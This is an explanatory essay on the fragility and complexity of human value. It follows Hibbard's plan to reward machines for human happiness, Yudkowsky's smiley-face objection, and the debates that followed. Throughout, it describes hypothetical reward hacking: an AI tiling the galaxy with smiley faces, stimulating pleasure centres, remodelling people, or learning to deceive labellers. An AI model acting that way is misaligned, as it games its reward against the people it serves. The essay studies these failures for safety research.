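# The fragility of human values, and why examples of happy and sad people are said not to capture them

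## The proposal to train machines on happy and sad people

Fragility of value is the claim that maximizing a goal slightly different from human values gives an outcome worth little by those values. Complexity of value is the claim that what people value has no short description, so a goal given in a few rules or a little code will leave much of it out. Both claims come from AI safety, the study of how to build very capable machines without people coming to harm, and writers on the subject often illustrate them with the same example. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines learn what happiness looks like from people's faces, voices and gestures, and that more powerful machines then receive rewards when people are happy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that such a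 machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard thought the objection absurd, though he gave up the proposal eleven years later for a different reason.

### Hibbard's two stages

Hibbard (2001) makes the proposal in about a paragraph of a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines*. The column is mostly about what minds far beyond human level would mean for society and even for religion. Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, followed by one or a few very large minds that would run on the servers behind everyday objects and talk with billions of people at once.

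Hibbard thought that laws would fail to make such a mind safe. The familiar example was Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Hibbard objected that laws are ambiguous and that somebody has to judge how they apply, and he disliked the prospect of a superintelligent machine searching them for loopholes. He preferred to start from how animals learn. Food and pain teach an animal because they strengthen or weaken the behaviour that led to them. Hibbard called basic values of this kind emotions. He proposed that designers choose the machine's emotions so that it would want people to be happy and to prosper, which he called love.

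In the first stage, fairly simple machines learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. Such a program is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. Trainers might collect thousands of recordings of people and label each one "happy" or "unhappy". The program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, then classifies recordings that nobody has labelled. In this example, it outputs +1 for happy and −1 for unhappy.

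In the second stage, engineers "hard-wire" the result permanently into a more complex machine. The classifier's answer serves as a reward signal, a number that a learning system receives during training and that strengthens the behaviour that preceded it. If the machine tells a joke and the classifier labels the listener's face as happy, the machine receives a +1 and becomes more likely to tell jokes. A frown makes jokes less likely. The listener's feelings affect the reward only through face, voice and posture.

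Hibbard also suggested that a machine could learn to predict future human happiness, just as investors were already using learning programs to predict the prices of securities. The machine would use these predictions as its values, and could do the same with measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth. This brings the design close to a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Unlike a reward, which comes after an action, a utility function ranks outcomes in advance, so a machine that has one can compare many plans and carry out the one with the highest score.

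The trainers want happiness, but the classifier measures expressions of happiness as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. The proxy usually works among ordinary people, since most people who smile at a joke are enjoying it. It may fail under greater optimization pressure, which is how hard and how widely a system searches for the options that score highest. A machine that can only choose between jokes will settle on funny ones, but one that can also design drugs, perform surgery or build lifelike dolls has other ways to obtain a +1. The wider it searches, the more of its options are unlike anything the trainers labelled.

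Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because that might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. For example, if two people score +1 and a third scores −1, their average is one third, but if the unhappy person dies, the average rises to 1. His model for the machine's values was the love of a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. He also ruled out any values in the machine's own interest, and he was wary even of a machine that wanted human company, since people might prefer to be left alone.

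The column uses a mother's love as an image but gives no rule for combining the happiness of billions of people, and it was not meant as an engineering document. Hibbard's larger hope was political. He doubted that voters would ever ban intelligent machines that offered wealth without work, but he thought they would accept regulations requiring the machines to love everyone, much as they accept safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

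### The smiley faces

The column condensed the draft of a book, which appeared in 2002 according to the publication list of SSEC, Hibbard's research centre at Wisconsin. By December 2002, Hibbard and Yudkowsky were disagreeing on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of AI. In *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Hibbard (2002) defended machines whose behaviour is reinforced by human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that his own designs for "Friendly" AI did not use reinforcement that way. Under the same heading, Yudkowsky (2002) also objected to the word "machine" for something millions of times smarter than a human.

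The objection that lasted came in 2006, in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's two stages as an example of technical failure, alongside a story about a neural network (a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples). The US Army had hoped to use the network to detect camouflaged tanks, but it had learned to detect cloudy days instead. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) preserved the next passage, in which Yudkowsky asked whether such a network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If an AI with such code had the power of a superintelligence, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

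A smiley face a few molecules across needs far less matter than a living person with a smile. If the classifier gives +1 to each, and the machine's score grows with the number of smiles, then a kilogram of matter yields an enormously higher score as smiley faces than as part of a person. A machine that searches widely enough will discover this, even if it hates no one and is wrong about nothing in the world. The whole argument depends on the assumption that the classifier gives the tiny smiley face and the smiling person the same score.

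Yudkowsky (2006) explained in an email of 6 June that he quoted Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to quote named people and Hibbard had published the idea in a journal. Many other AI researchers, he said, had made similar mistakes in conversation or on mailing lists. He opened a later essay, *Magical Categories* (2008), with the same passage from Hibbard, and remarked that nobody could call it a straw man because Hibbard had gone on to write a whole book about the idea.

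Hibbard objected at once, and the two men argued by email for ten days in June 2006 under the heading *Re: Two draft papers*. In his message of 5 June, Hibbard (2006) made three complaints. He said he had never specified that the learning should use neural networks like the Army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than any person, and that tiny molecular pictures would certainly not fool it. He also said he had replaced his 2001 idea with a better one, which Yudkowsky ought to criticize instead. In his public reply he put the second complaint more sharply. He wrote that Yudkowsky assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face, and that this contradiction was chosen for dramatic effect.

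Yudkowsky replied that the tank story illustrated a general difficulty of supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), and that Hibbard had produced no algorithm free of it. The machine would not inspect its classifier and reject it as faulty, because "The AI *is* the code." Timing is also a problem; the machine cannot build molecular smiley faces early on, so no trainer can label one "not a smile" then. Once it can build them, a vast number of tiny smiles far outweigh the frowns of a few billion people.

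On 7 June, Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) must lead to a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Hibbard wrote that the Army's network was a failure of intelligence. He argued that the smiley-face story was a failure of friendliness only if the machine was assumed to be intelligent in general but absurdly unintelligent at recognizing humans and their emotions. Yudkowsky answered that he meant a failure of friendliness. On 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) granted that a superintelligence could easily tell smiley faces from happy people, but argued that the examples alone do not determine how a learned classifier will categorize them.

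This disposes of the contradiction, I think most readers would agree, at least in the form Hibbard gave it.

A machine can tell two objects apart and still have a goal that gives them the same score. Hibbard's complaint about evidence has more force, because an anecdote about a primitive network and a rhetorical question do not show that every learner would fail. Yudkowsky wrote on 6 June that he was arguing that the proposal destroys the world, but his reasoning of 12 June supports only the weaker claim that it might.

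On 15 June, Hibbard (2006) made two final points. First, he argued that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, and that many algorithms fall under it, known and unknown, including evolution and the scientific method. The failure of one algorithm therefore could not refute him. Second, he argued that people agree very widely about what is and is not a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as they do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them.

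### From recognition to life satisfaction

That last argument rests on a revision Hibbard made in 2004, in a paper for a symposium of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. He quoted the paper's central passage to Yudkowsky. In it, he wrote that ordinary supervised learning could produce a fixed ability to recognize happiness, but that an ability that keeps learning would be safer because the world changes, especially once intelligent machines are at work in it. So he proposed two sets of learning processes that run side by side. One set learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and agreement from humans reinforces it. The other learns how to act, and its reward is human happiness as the first set currently defines it.

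If the machine mistakes a polite grimace for joy, the mistake is permanent under the 2001 design, while the 2004 design lets people disagree and so change the definition. But the people whose agreement counts are, in Hibbard's words, the "currently recognized set of humans", and the machine's own classifier identifies these humans. An error about who is human would therefore corrupt the agreement meant to correct it. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs. In place of smiley faces, he imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which the machine would count as human agreement.

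Hibbard's change of mind was a limited one at this point. On 7 June he repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he was not sure that it would inevitably fail, and he kept the collective long-term happiness of humanity as the basic value. He also asked for a fairer test, and listed six conditions for it:

- The machine recognizes humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning as humans change.
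- It values people after death at the maximally unhappy value.
- It combines the happiness of many people in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no motive simply to raise or lower their number.
- It weights unhappiness more heavily than happiness.
- It builds models of every human and of what makes each one happy in the long term.
- It models how people's interactions affect their happiness.

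Some of these conditions repair the gap in the column. In the example of the three people, the dead person now stays in the average at −1, so the average remains one third and the machine gains nothing from the death. Yudkowsky compared the list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. This was consistent with his position, because the first condition assumes what is in dispute and the other five refine what the machine does with it.

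Another member of SL4, Robin Lee Powell, accepted the conditions but raised a different objection. He said that a machine that met all six could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied on 8 June that the target should be "long-term life satisfaction" rather than immediate pleasure, a distinction he drew from psychological research on well-being. He argued that people do not regard someone in permanent artificial bliss as satisfied with life. They look for activity, love, meaningful work and good conversation, and the machine would share their judgement. Powell was not persuaded, and answered that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

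Hibbard referred Powell to an online paper from the previous year, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), which called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines so that they would not reverse the long trend toward human equality. By 2008 he had combined this political goal with the new target in a proposed social contract, which would require any mind that wanted much more than normal human intelligence to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds.

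### What Hibbard conceded in 2012

In September 2012, Hibbard withdrew the idea in a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). He wrote that the AI would maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans so that it could more easily give them long-term life satisfaction. He described this as a case of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter had set out in a 2005 book and Daniel Dewey in the paper *Learning What to Value*. The concession covers Hibbard's publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008, all of which he declared superseded by a new paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*.

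He still called the claim about smiley faces an error, pointed to his earlier explanation of why, and added that his admission of the "true error" made the argument "moot". He did not write that life satisfaction was a bad thing to want for people.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the classifier is wrong because it counts a molecular picture as a happy person. In the one that Hibbard accepted, the classifier may be right about every person, because the machine makes people who really are content with very little. This failure is much closer to Powell's 2006 complaint than to Yudkowsky's. "Moot" is a fair enough verdict on the design, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject it. But it leaves open whether a machine can learn a concept of happiness that stays accurate when a powerful system maximizes it, and any later design that relies on learned concepts will face the same question.

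### The dispute in 2022

Ten years later, after machine learning had advanced a great deal, two commenters on an online forum discussed the matter again. One defended Yudkowsky and restated his objection in everyday terms. He argued that human values are fragile and that nobody can approximate them by letting an AI interact with many happy people and giving it positive reward, then with many sad people and giving it negative reward.

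This restatement of Hibbard's plan is loose. It drops the separate classifier and rewards the machine for being around happy people, whereas Hibbard wanted to reward it when people were happy and have it predict what would make them happy. A machine trained the looser way might learn to avoid sad people. The other commenter replied that the restatement confused two issues. The first is whether Hibbard's approach would learn a stable, robust concept of happiness, fit to be the goal of a very capable machine. The second is whether, if it did, happiness is what people want. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's original objection concerned only the first, since a machine that makes smiley faces has not learned happiness at all. The commenter did not expect the 2001 plan to work as written, but he thought modern learning systems might acquire a reasonable proxy for what people want, even though nobody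 can write it down. He also thought happiness would probably do as a target if it included things like curiosity and self-actualization.

Yudkowsky's defender offered a more careful version of the smiley-face example. He argued that human labellers make mistakes, so a classifier matches their labels best if it learns what looks happy to humans, mistakes included. A machine that maximized this would become very good at deceiving people. He also raised a difficulty that neither issue covers, which is that nobody knows how to make a machine aim at a concept, even a perfectly clear one. His opponent thought this step was straightforward. A classifier turns a complicated input into a category and a utility function turns one into a number, so he thought a classifier could serve as a utility function, provided that it judged predicted states of the world rather than video frames.

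They also misunderstood each other for a time over the word "learn". A very capable machine may learn what human happiness is as one more fact about the world, but both commenters agreed that this understanding alone would not make the machine care about it. In Hibbard's plan, a simpler machine learns the concept first and that concept becomes the later machine's goal, so he never relied on such understanding to make the machine care.

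The exchange raises three questions that the smiley-face example blurs together. The first is whether training on faces and voices yields a concept of happiness that still sorts cases as people would wish in unfamiliar situations and under strong optimization pressure. The second is whether a capable machine would pursue that concept, which Hibbard assumed when he spoke of hard-wiring it. The third is whether happiness is the right target. The error Hibbard admitted in 2012 concerns this third question, because his machine recognizes satisfaction correctly and pursues it faithfully, but does so by remaking people.

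## How much information human values contain

Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard rests partly on the claim, which others share, that nobody could specify what people want in a page of code. If that were possible, a programmer could write the page and give it to the machine, and nobody would need to train a classifier on thousands of faces. Yudkowsky and others make the claim precise using Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from computer science defined as the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing.

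### Measuring a goal in bits

A string of a million characters that repeats "ab" over and over has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A million characters from a random source almost certainly have no such program, and the shortest way to print them is more or less to quote them in full. If x is the string, p a program, |p| its length in bits and U the programming language, then

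K(x) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = x.

The choice of programming language changes the answer by at most a fixed amount. Anyone can run a program from one language in another by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x.

A goal has a complexity too, since a programmer can write a utility function as a program. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, considers an AI whose preferences programmers must finish in advance and which can learn nothing more from people afterwards. It states that these preferences must contain a large amount of data for the AI's actions to be acceptably right. This thesis concerns goals that state directly what is good, not "meta" goals such as an instruction to study people and find out what they want.

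Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A very small program might, in principle, re-run whole evolutionary histories until it found a species much like humanity, and then read off that species' values. By this measure, human values would be simple. Arbital rules out such a program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way. The thesis is therefore about short programs that somebody could acceptably run.

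No one can expect a proof that human values are complex. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, and no fixed system of axioms can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold. An opponent could refute the claim by producing a short program that captures human values, while its defenders can only explain why they do not expect to see one.

### The burning building

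The best-known explanation of why human values contain so much information is a story in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man in a wheelchair cannot reach his elderly mother, who is inside a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to replay the next few moments until it reaches an acceptable future. The pump has no mind and cannot understand English, so he has to describe his wish in terms its sensors can measure. He uses a photograph to identify her body, and sets the pump so that it is more likely to accept a future the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the sky, which takes her away from the building as he specified.

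He could forbid explosions by having the pump reject any future that scatters the building's materials over a large volume. But then she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He could add clauses against crumbling walls, and against waiting until the fire is out so that a rescue worker can carry out the body. Each clause rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible. The pump has an emergency regret button and rejects almost any future in which the user presses it, but in the story a burning beam kills the man before he can reach the button.

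He wanted his mother to live, but he had asked only for distance. A wish for her life would also leave things out. He would rather she came out without burns, so he also values her health. He would rather a firefighter led her out than a giant purple monster seized her, so he cares about her state of mind too. If a wormhole dropped her on a desert island, she would be alive and well but cut off from everyone she knows. The rescue might also mean losing the family dog, a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. He has views about all of these, though he had no reason to think of them before. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

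The explosion is less inevitable than the story makes it seem. The final probability of a future depends on its probability without the pump, multiplied by the chance that the pump accepts it. If, without the pump, a rescue has a chance of one in ten and an explosion that throws the mother clear has a chance of one in a million, the rescue remains 100,000 times as likely when the pump is equally likely to accept either. In an aside about a machine that pays out money, Yudkowsky sets the pump to be ten times as likely to accept $100 as $10. If acceptance increased with distance in the same way, the pump would be ten times as likely to accept an explosion that threw her ten times as far as a rescuer would carry her, but the rescue would still be 10,000 times as likely to happen. To set off the gas main, the pump would need a rule that favored distance much more steeply, and therefore much greater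 optimization pressure.

But a gentle pump works only because firefighters already want to save people, and they supply the preferences that the man left out. His wish still doesn't cover burns or dogs. The harder the pump pushes towards futures that nobody would ordinarily bring about, the less other people's values can fill the gaps.

Arbital applies the same pattern to happiness. Someone asks an AI for "worthwhile happiness", and it proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and after more correction, a person inside a perfect simulation. People then object that they want their beliefs to be true and their relationships to be real, and the AI has to ask what makes a relationship good. If the AI could not have worked out any of these objections from the earlier ones, each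 one adds information, and the definition of worthwhile happiness gets longer.

### One value or many

William Frankena, an American moral philosopher, tried to list the things people value for their own sake. His list appears in his book *Ethics*, which Yudkowsky (2011) cites in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, and includes life and health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, fairness, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good name. It ends with "etc.", which the LessWrong forum's wiki entry on *complexity of value* calls "the tricky part" because a great many values may be missing. According to the same entry, a desire to survive accounts for a great many human choices, but cannot account for all of them.

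A long list of values could still reduce to one if the others were only means to it. Freedom, for example, might matter only because people who gain a little of it often become a little happier. Arbital tests this idea by considering other ways to produce the happiness. A machine with only a little influence might well promote freedom, but a very powerful one could set brains directly to maximum happiness and leave freedom out. Anyone who thinks this leaves out something of value wants freedom at least partly for its own sake.

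Monists, who hold that only one thing is good in itself, can deny this last step. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and some philosophers still defend hedonism. They can argue that friendship and knowledge seem valuable in themselves because they have so reliably brought people pleasure. A list of what people seem to value does not refute that explanation. Arbital concedes that nobody can settle the thesis for certain without first determining what makes a claim about value correct.

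Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, later named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a machine that follows hedonism literally in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. What the machine does depends on the definition of pleasure. If any reward signal in any device counts, the program can be short, and the machine may build trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward set as high as possible. If only human pleasure counts, the programmer needs neuroscience. The research they cite describes pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, and the program would have to identify those regions and the activity that adds it. So a hedonist's goal perhaps cannot be both short and recognizably human. The objection to the tiny minds rests only on intuition, though, and a committed hedonist may say that the intuition is mistaken.

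Muehlhauser and Helm also describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand, and few of the men noticed. The rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. This is good evidence that people cannot reliably report what they want, but weaker evidence that what they want is complicated, because people can be wrong about a simple motive too. Their survey of brain research is more relevant to complexity, since it describes separate systems for habits and for planning that both contribute to what a person chooses.

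They also concede to the monists that if people knew more and could choose their own desires, their values might become simpler. Perhaps nobody would still demand regular ice cream, for example. The brain's planning system might also hold a fairly consistent set of values that habits obscure. But reflection can also add distinctions that nobody had noticed before, and Frankena's long list was the work of a philosopher who had reflected.

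### Why values might lack a simple core

Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect a long list in *Thou Art Godshatter*, published eleven days before the story of the pump. Natural selection favours genes only according to how many copies they leave. A person who cared about nothing else would have no use for contraception and would stop eating sweets as soon as they did more harm than good. But early brains could not have pursued such an abstract aim, since even biologists have only recently worked out what leads to reproductive success. Animals instead evolved rewards for nearer things that usually went along with it, such as sugar, fat, sex, status and the discovery of useful facts. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to obtain these existing rewards. Selection on one criterion had therefore produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire" instead of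 a single aim.

On this account, the shards need not reduce to one another, because each arose to solve a different problem. LessWrong presents the account only as a hypothesis, and that caution seems right. The account explains why people would have many drives, but drives with separate origins could still aim at the same kind of experience, as a hedonist would say they do.

Arbital contrasts human values with reasoning about facts, which in principle comes down to a few rules, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and updating beliefs to fit the evidence. Natural selection favoured brains that could find fruit and spot a rival's plot, and those same brains later worked out general relativity. A machine that learns to answer many kinds of factual question may therefore pick up the rules behind all of them. If human values don't come down to a few rules, a machine that behaves well in three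 kinds of situation may still go wrong in a fourth.

A critic might reply that sympathy is a core of this kind, since people have extended it from relatives to strangers and even to animals. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that sympathy was an accident. Early humans could predict one another by using their own brains as a template, and they came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling. This may be why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. A machine does not begin with a human brain, so it would have to learn about people in some other way. The supplement offers this as a guess, but if something like it is true, even a simple human core would not necessarily develop in a machine on its own.

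Arbital also makes a counting argument, which is the weakest of the grounds. There are far more long strings than short programs, so most 1,000-byte strings have no much shorter description. Arbital says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 could be compressed to 990 bytes. That is true but far too cautious, because ten bytes are 80 bits and the real fraction is below one in 10²³. However, this reasoning applies to strings picked at random. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can generate them. Human values also come from some process, so the odds for a random string are little guide to them unless that process was itself full of accidents. Support for that condition has to come from the evolutionary argument.

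### What the genome can hold

The human genome puts a limit on how much of this complexity people can inherit. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, roughly the plain text of 1,550 novels at half a megabyte each. Much of the sequence is repetitive, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain, so the inherited part of human values must be a good deal smaller. (The genome also needs a living cell to read it, much as a program needs a computer, but cells work in much the same way in other mammals and probably hold little that is specific to human values.)

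A ceiling of 775 megabytes is easily compatible with Arbital's claim that Frankena's list will not fit on one page of code. If a page holds about 3,000 characters, the genome could hold about 260,000 pages. Human values could need a thousandth of that and still be hopeless to write by hand. They could also need much less, since the ceiling doesn't set a minimum.

Culture adds information that the genome does not contain. *Human Values Are Contingent* credits Christian universalism, the belief that all people are equal before God, with helping to end slavery. People's genes hardly changed while their societies turned against slavery. A program might therefore need some of people's history as well as their biology to describe what they value now.

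Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, give development an even larger role. In their 2022 shard theory, the genome supplies fairly crude reward circuits, and people acquire most of their values by learning. When a baby tastes juice, a circuit responds to the sugar, and the brain strengthens whatever led up to it, such as reaching for the carton. Over the years, many such events produce desires that depend on the situation and concern things the circuits cannot detect, such as the desire for money, which nobody is born with. Turner has also argued that genes would have great difficulty specifying this desire directly, because a brain forms its concept of money long after the genes have laid down the basic wiring.

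This is a real objection to one way of using the complexity thesis against Hibbard, which is to infer from his machine's simple reward that its values would be just as simple. If Turner and Pope are right, people are a counterexample, because they have complex values despite simple rewards. *Thou Art Godshatter* makes a similar point about evolution, whose single criterion produced creatures that care about music.

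The machine could still end up with very complicated values that people would hate. In reply to the idea of raising an AI like a child, *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that culture shaped people as it did because of the details of their brains, and that another species would have reacted differently to the same events. Even people with very similar brains disagree a good deal. Turner and Pope can answer that most people still grow up caring about others, so the process cannot be extremely delicate, and that engineers may learn from it which rewards and experiences matter. That seems a reasonable research programme. Researchers would still have to find the missing information, but there would be less of it, perhaps a description of a few circuits and an upbringing.

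### Writing a goal out and pointing to it

All the lengths so far assume a machine that starts with nothing. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) defines a second measure, conditional complexity, for cases in which the program receives some other object free of charge:

K(y | z) = the smallest |p| for which U(p, z) = y.

If z is the same as y, the program only has to copy its input, so the conditional complexity K(y | z) is close to zero. The text of *Hamlet* takes more than a hundred thousand characters to write out, but anyone who has Shakespeare's complete works on a disk can produce it with one short command. According to *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009), the information that z contains about y is K(y) − K(y | z). If y is *Hamlet* and z is the disk, this is nearly all the information in the play.

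Let V be a function that captures human values, and suppose it would take 100 megabytes to write from scratch. Let M be a detailed model of people, which a capable machine would need anyway to predict what they do. If V is one of a billion parts of M, a 30-bit label is enough to pick it out, because 30 bits can distinguish slightly more than a billion things. K(V) is still 100 megabytes, but K(V | M) is only the length of the label plus a short instruction to look up V.

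Frankena's list depends on this, since it takes well under a page of English and is useful only to readers who know what friendship is. Yudkowsky did not argue that a machine could never know such things. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the story is about the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want, and makes no claim about what one could predict or understand. His 2011 paper recommended that machines learn human values in detail. The complexity thesis therefore counts heavily against a goal written by hand, but much less against Hibbard's plan, which takes its information from people.

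Whether a short pointer exists depends on whether M contains V as a distinct part. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that it might. He calls a summary a natural abstraction if many different learners would arrive at it because of how the world works. For example, the temperature and pressure of a tank of gas capture nearly everything about the gas that affects things at a distance. Wentworth suggested that human values may be such a summary, since anything that has to predict people will do better if it knows what they want. Language models that give sensible moral judgements in ordinary cases are some evidence for this view.

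Human values may well be an evolutionary accident that no distant civilization would think of, but this threatens the idea less than it first appears to, because a machine on Earth is surrounded by people and has good reason to model them. A more awkward problem is that the best summary for predicting people describes what they actually pursue, including their addictions and mistakes. What they would endorse on reflection may be a different function with a longer pointer. A summary also leaves out detail, and anyone who believes that value is fragile will worry that the missing detail is essential.

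A 30-bit pointer is useful only to somebody who knows which 30 bits to use. Near V, the model may also contain a function for what people say they value and another for what makes them smile, and Hibbard would have to use his labels to pick out V. Each label of "happy" or "unhappy" carries at most one bit, so 10,000 labels carry at most 1,250 bytes. That is far too little to specify a 100-megabyte function, but far more than enough to select one function from a billion, as long as the functions give different answers for some of the recordings. If the happy people in the recordings are also the ones who smile, the labels fit V and the smile function equally well, and another 10,000 recordings of the same kind will not distinguish them.

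## What a machine learns from labelled faces and voices

Psychologists have studied how often people are happy without smiling, or smile without being happy, and the answer is very often.

### What a face reveals

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than a thousand studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They asked how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, how often people make the same face without feeling that emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also smile out of politeness and scowl in concentration. Much of the older evidence for universal expressions came from experiments in which viewers matched exaggerated poses to a short list of emotion words. Viewers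 agreed much less when they had to find their own words.

*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled experiments that recorded both what people felt and what their faces did. The full expected expression accompanied the emotion in about 13 per cent of cases, or 23 per cent including partial expressions. The correlation between the strength of a feeling and the strength of its expression was 0.30, so either one accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other. These are averages over several emotions, and the match may be closer for smiles than for other expressions.

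Hibbard also wanted voices and body language, and there is evidence that this would help. Hillel Aviezer and colleagues (2012) showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers could tell winners from losers by the body alone, but not by the face alone. When the researchers pasted a winner's face onto a loser's body, viewers' ratings matched the body.

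Even with better recordings, the labels may record smiles rather than happiness. Suppose that half the people in a collection are happy, and that 60 per cent of the happy people smile, as do 20 per cent of the unhappy ones. A program that answers "happy" when it detects a smile and "unhappy" otherwise will classify 70 per cent of the people correctly. But if the trainers also labelled people by whether they smiled, the program will match every label, and its perfect test score will hide its errors about the other 30 per cent.

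Hibbard claimed that recognition would one day exceed human accuracy. Tests of emotion-recognition software commonly use posed photographs and take the intended pose or the viewers' verdict as the right answer, so a high score shows only that the software agrees with people about poses. To do better than a human observer, the program needs labels from another source, such as people's own accounts of how they feel, though these have problems too, as they do in surveys of happiness. Hibbard's plan doesn't rule out collecting such accounts, but he never said who would write the labels.

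### Two classifications that fit the same labels

Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* that labels would not be enough even if every one were correct. In his imaginary training set, three smiles are labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labelled negative. The machine later becomes a superintelligence and encounters new things, including another smile, some galaxies, some nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. Counting only the new smile as positive would fit every training label, but so would counting the molecular smiley faces as well.

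Yudkowsky had already granted Hibbard that a machine could easily tell a smiley face from a human one, but deciding whether the difference matters is harder. Nothing in an image labels it a smile, so whether it counts as one depends on what the category is for. Someone sorting paintings might well put the Mona Lisa among the smiles, although she is only paint. Hibbard would leave her out because he has a different purpose, which the photographs don't contain.

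A small example shows how little the labels determine. If we classify objects by whether they have an upturned mouth, are alive, and are large enough to see, there are eight kinds. The trainers label the four visible kinds.

| Object | Upturned mouth | Alive | Visible | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | yes | yes | yes | + |
| Frowning person | no | yes | yes | − |
| Smiling statue | yes | no | yes | − |
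| Car | no | no | yes | − |
| Microscopic smiling creature | yes | yes | no | none |
| Microscopic frowning creature | no | yes | no | none |
| Molecular smiley face | yes | no | no | none |
| Grain of dust | no | no | no | none |

A concept here is any rule that gives each of the eight objects a plus or a minus. There are 2⁸, or 256, such rules. Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so 16 are left after four labels. Eight of these give the molecular smiley face a plus and eight give it a minus, and the rules split just as evenly on each of the other three unlabelled objects. A fifth label would leave eight rules, which would still split four to four on each remaining object. A learner that treats all the surviving rules alike therefore learns nothing about an object until somebody labels it, even though the smiling statue has already been labelled a minus.

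Real images make the numbers larger. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. The number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that number. Ten thousand labels reduce the exponent by ten thousand, a negligible fraction of it.

Every learner that works must therefore favour some concepts over others before it receives any labels. This is its inductive bias, and Yudkowsky wrote that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". A common bias favours simple rules. In the table, no single-attribute rule fits all four labels, and the only two-attribute rule that does is "upturned mouth and alive". A learner that favours short rules will choose it and correctly reject the molecular smiley face.

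Without the statue, though, "upturned mouth" alone fits the remaining three labels, so the same learner chooses that shorter rule and gives the molecular smiley face a plus. Yudkowsky's own training set has the same gap, because the only smiling things in it are the positive examples. Hibbard could have answered that trainers should include statues, dolls and billboards, which would be good advice. But the microscopic smiling creature still gets a plus in the table, so someone would have to think of including that too.

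Yudkowsky thought people underestimate this task because they make such judgements without noticing. When Hibbard pictures a molecular smiley face, he knows at once that it is not what he meant, and this seems to follow from the meaning of the word "smile". In Yudkowsky's view, Hibbard is instead judging each strange case by everything he wants for people. Yudkowsky called the mistake of crediting the word a belief in "magical categories", simple words that seem to contain all the behaviour a designer needs.

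### The tank detector

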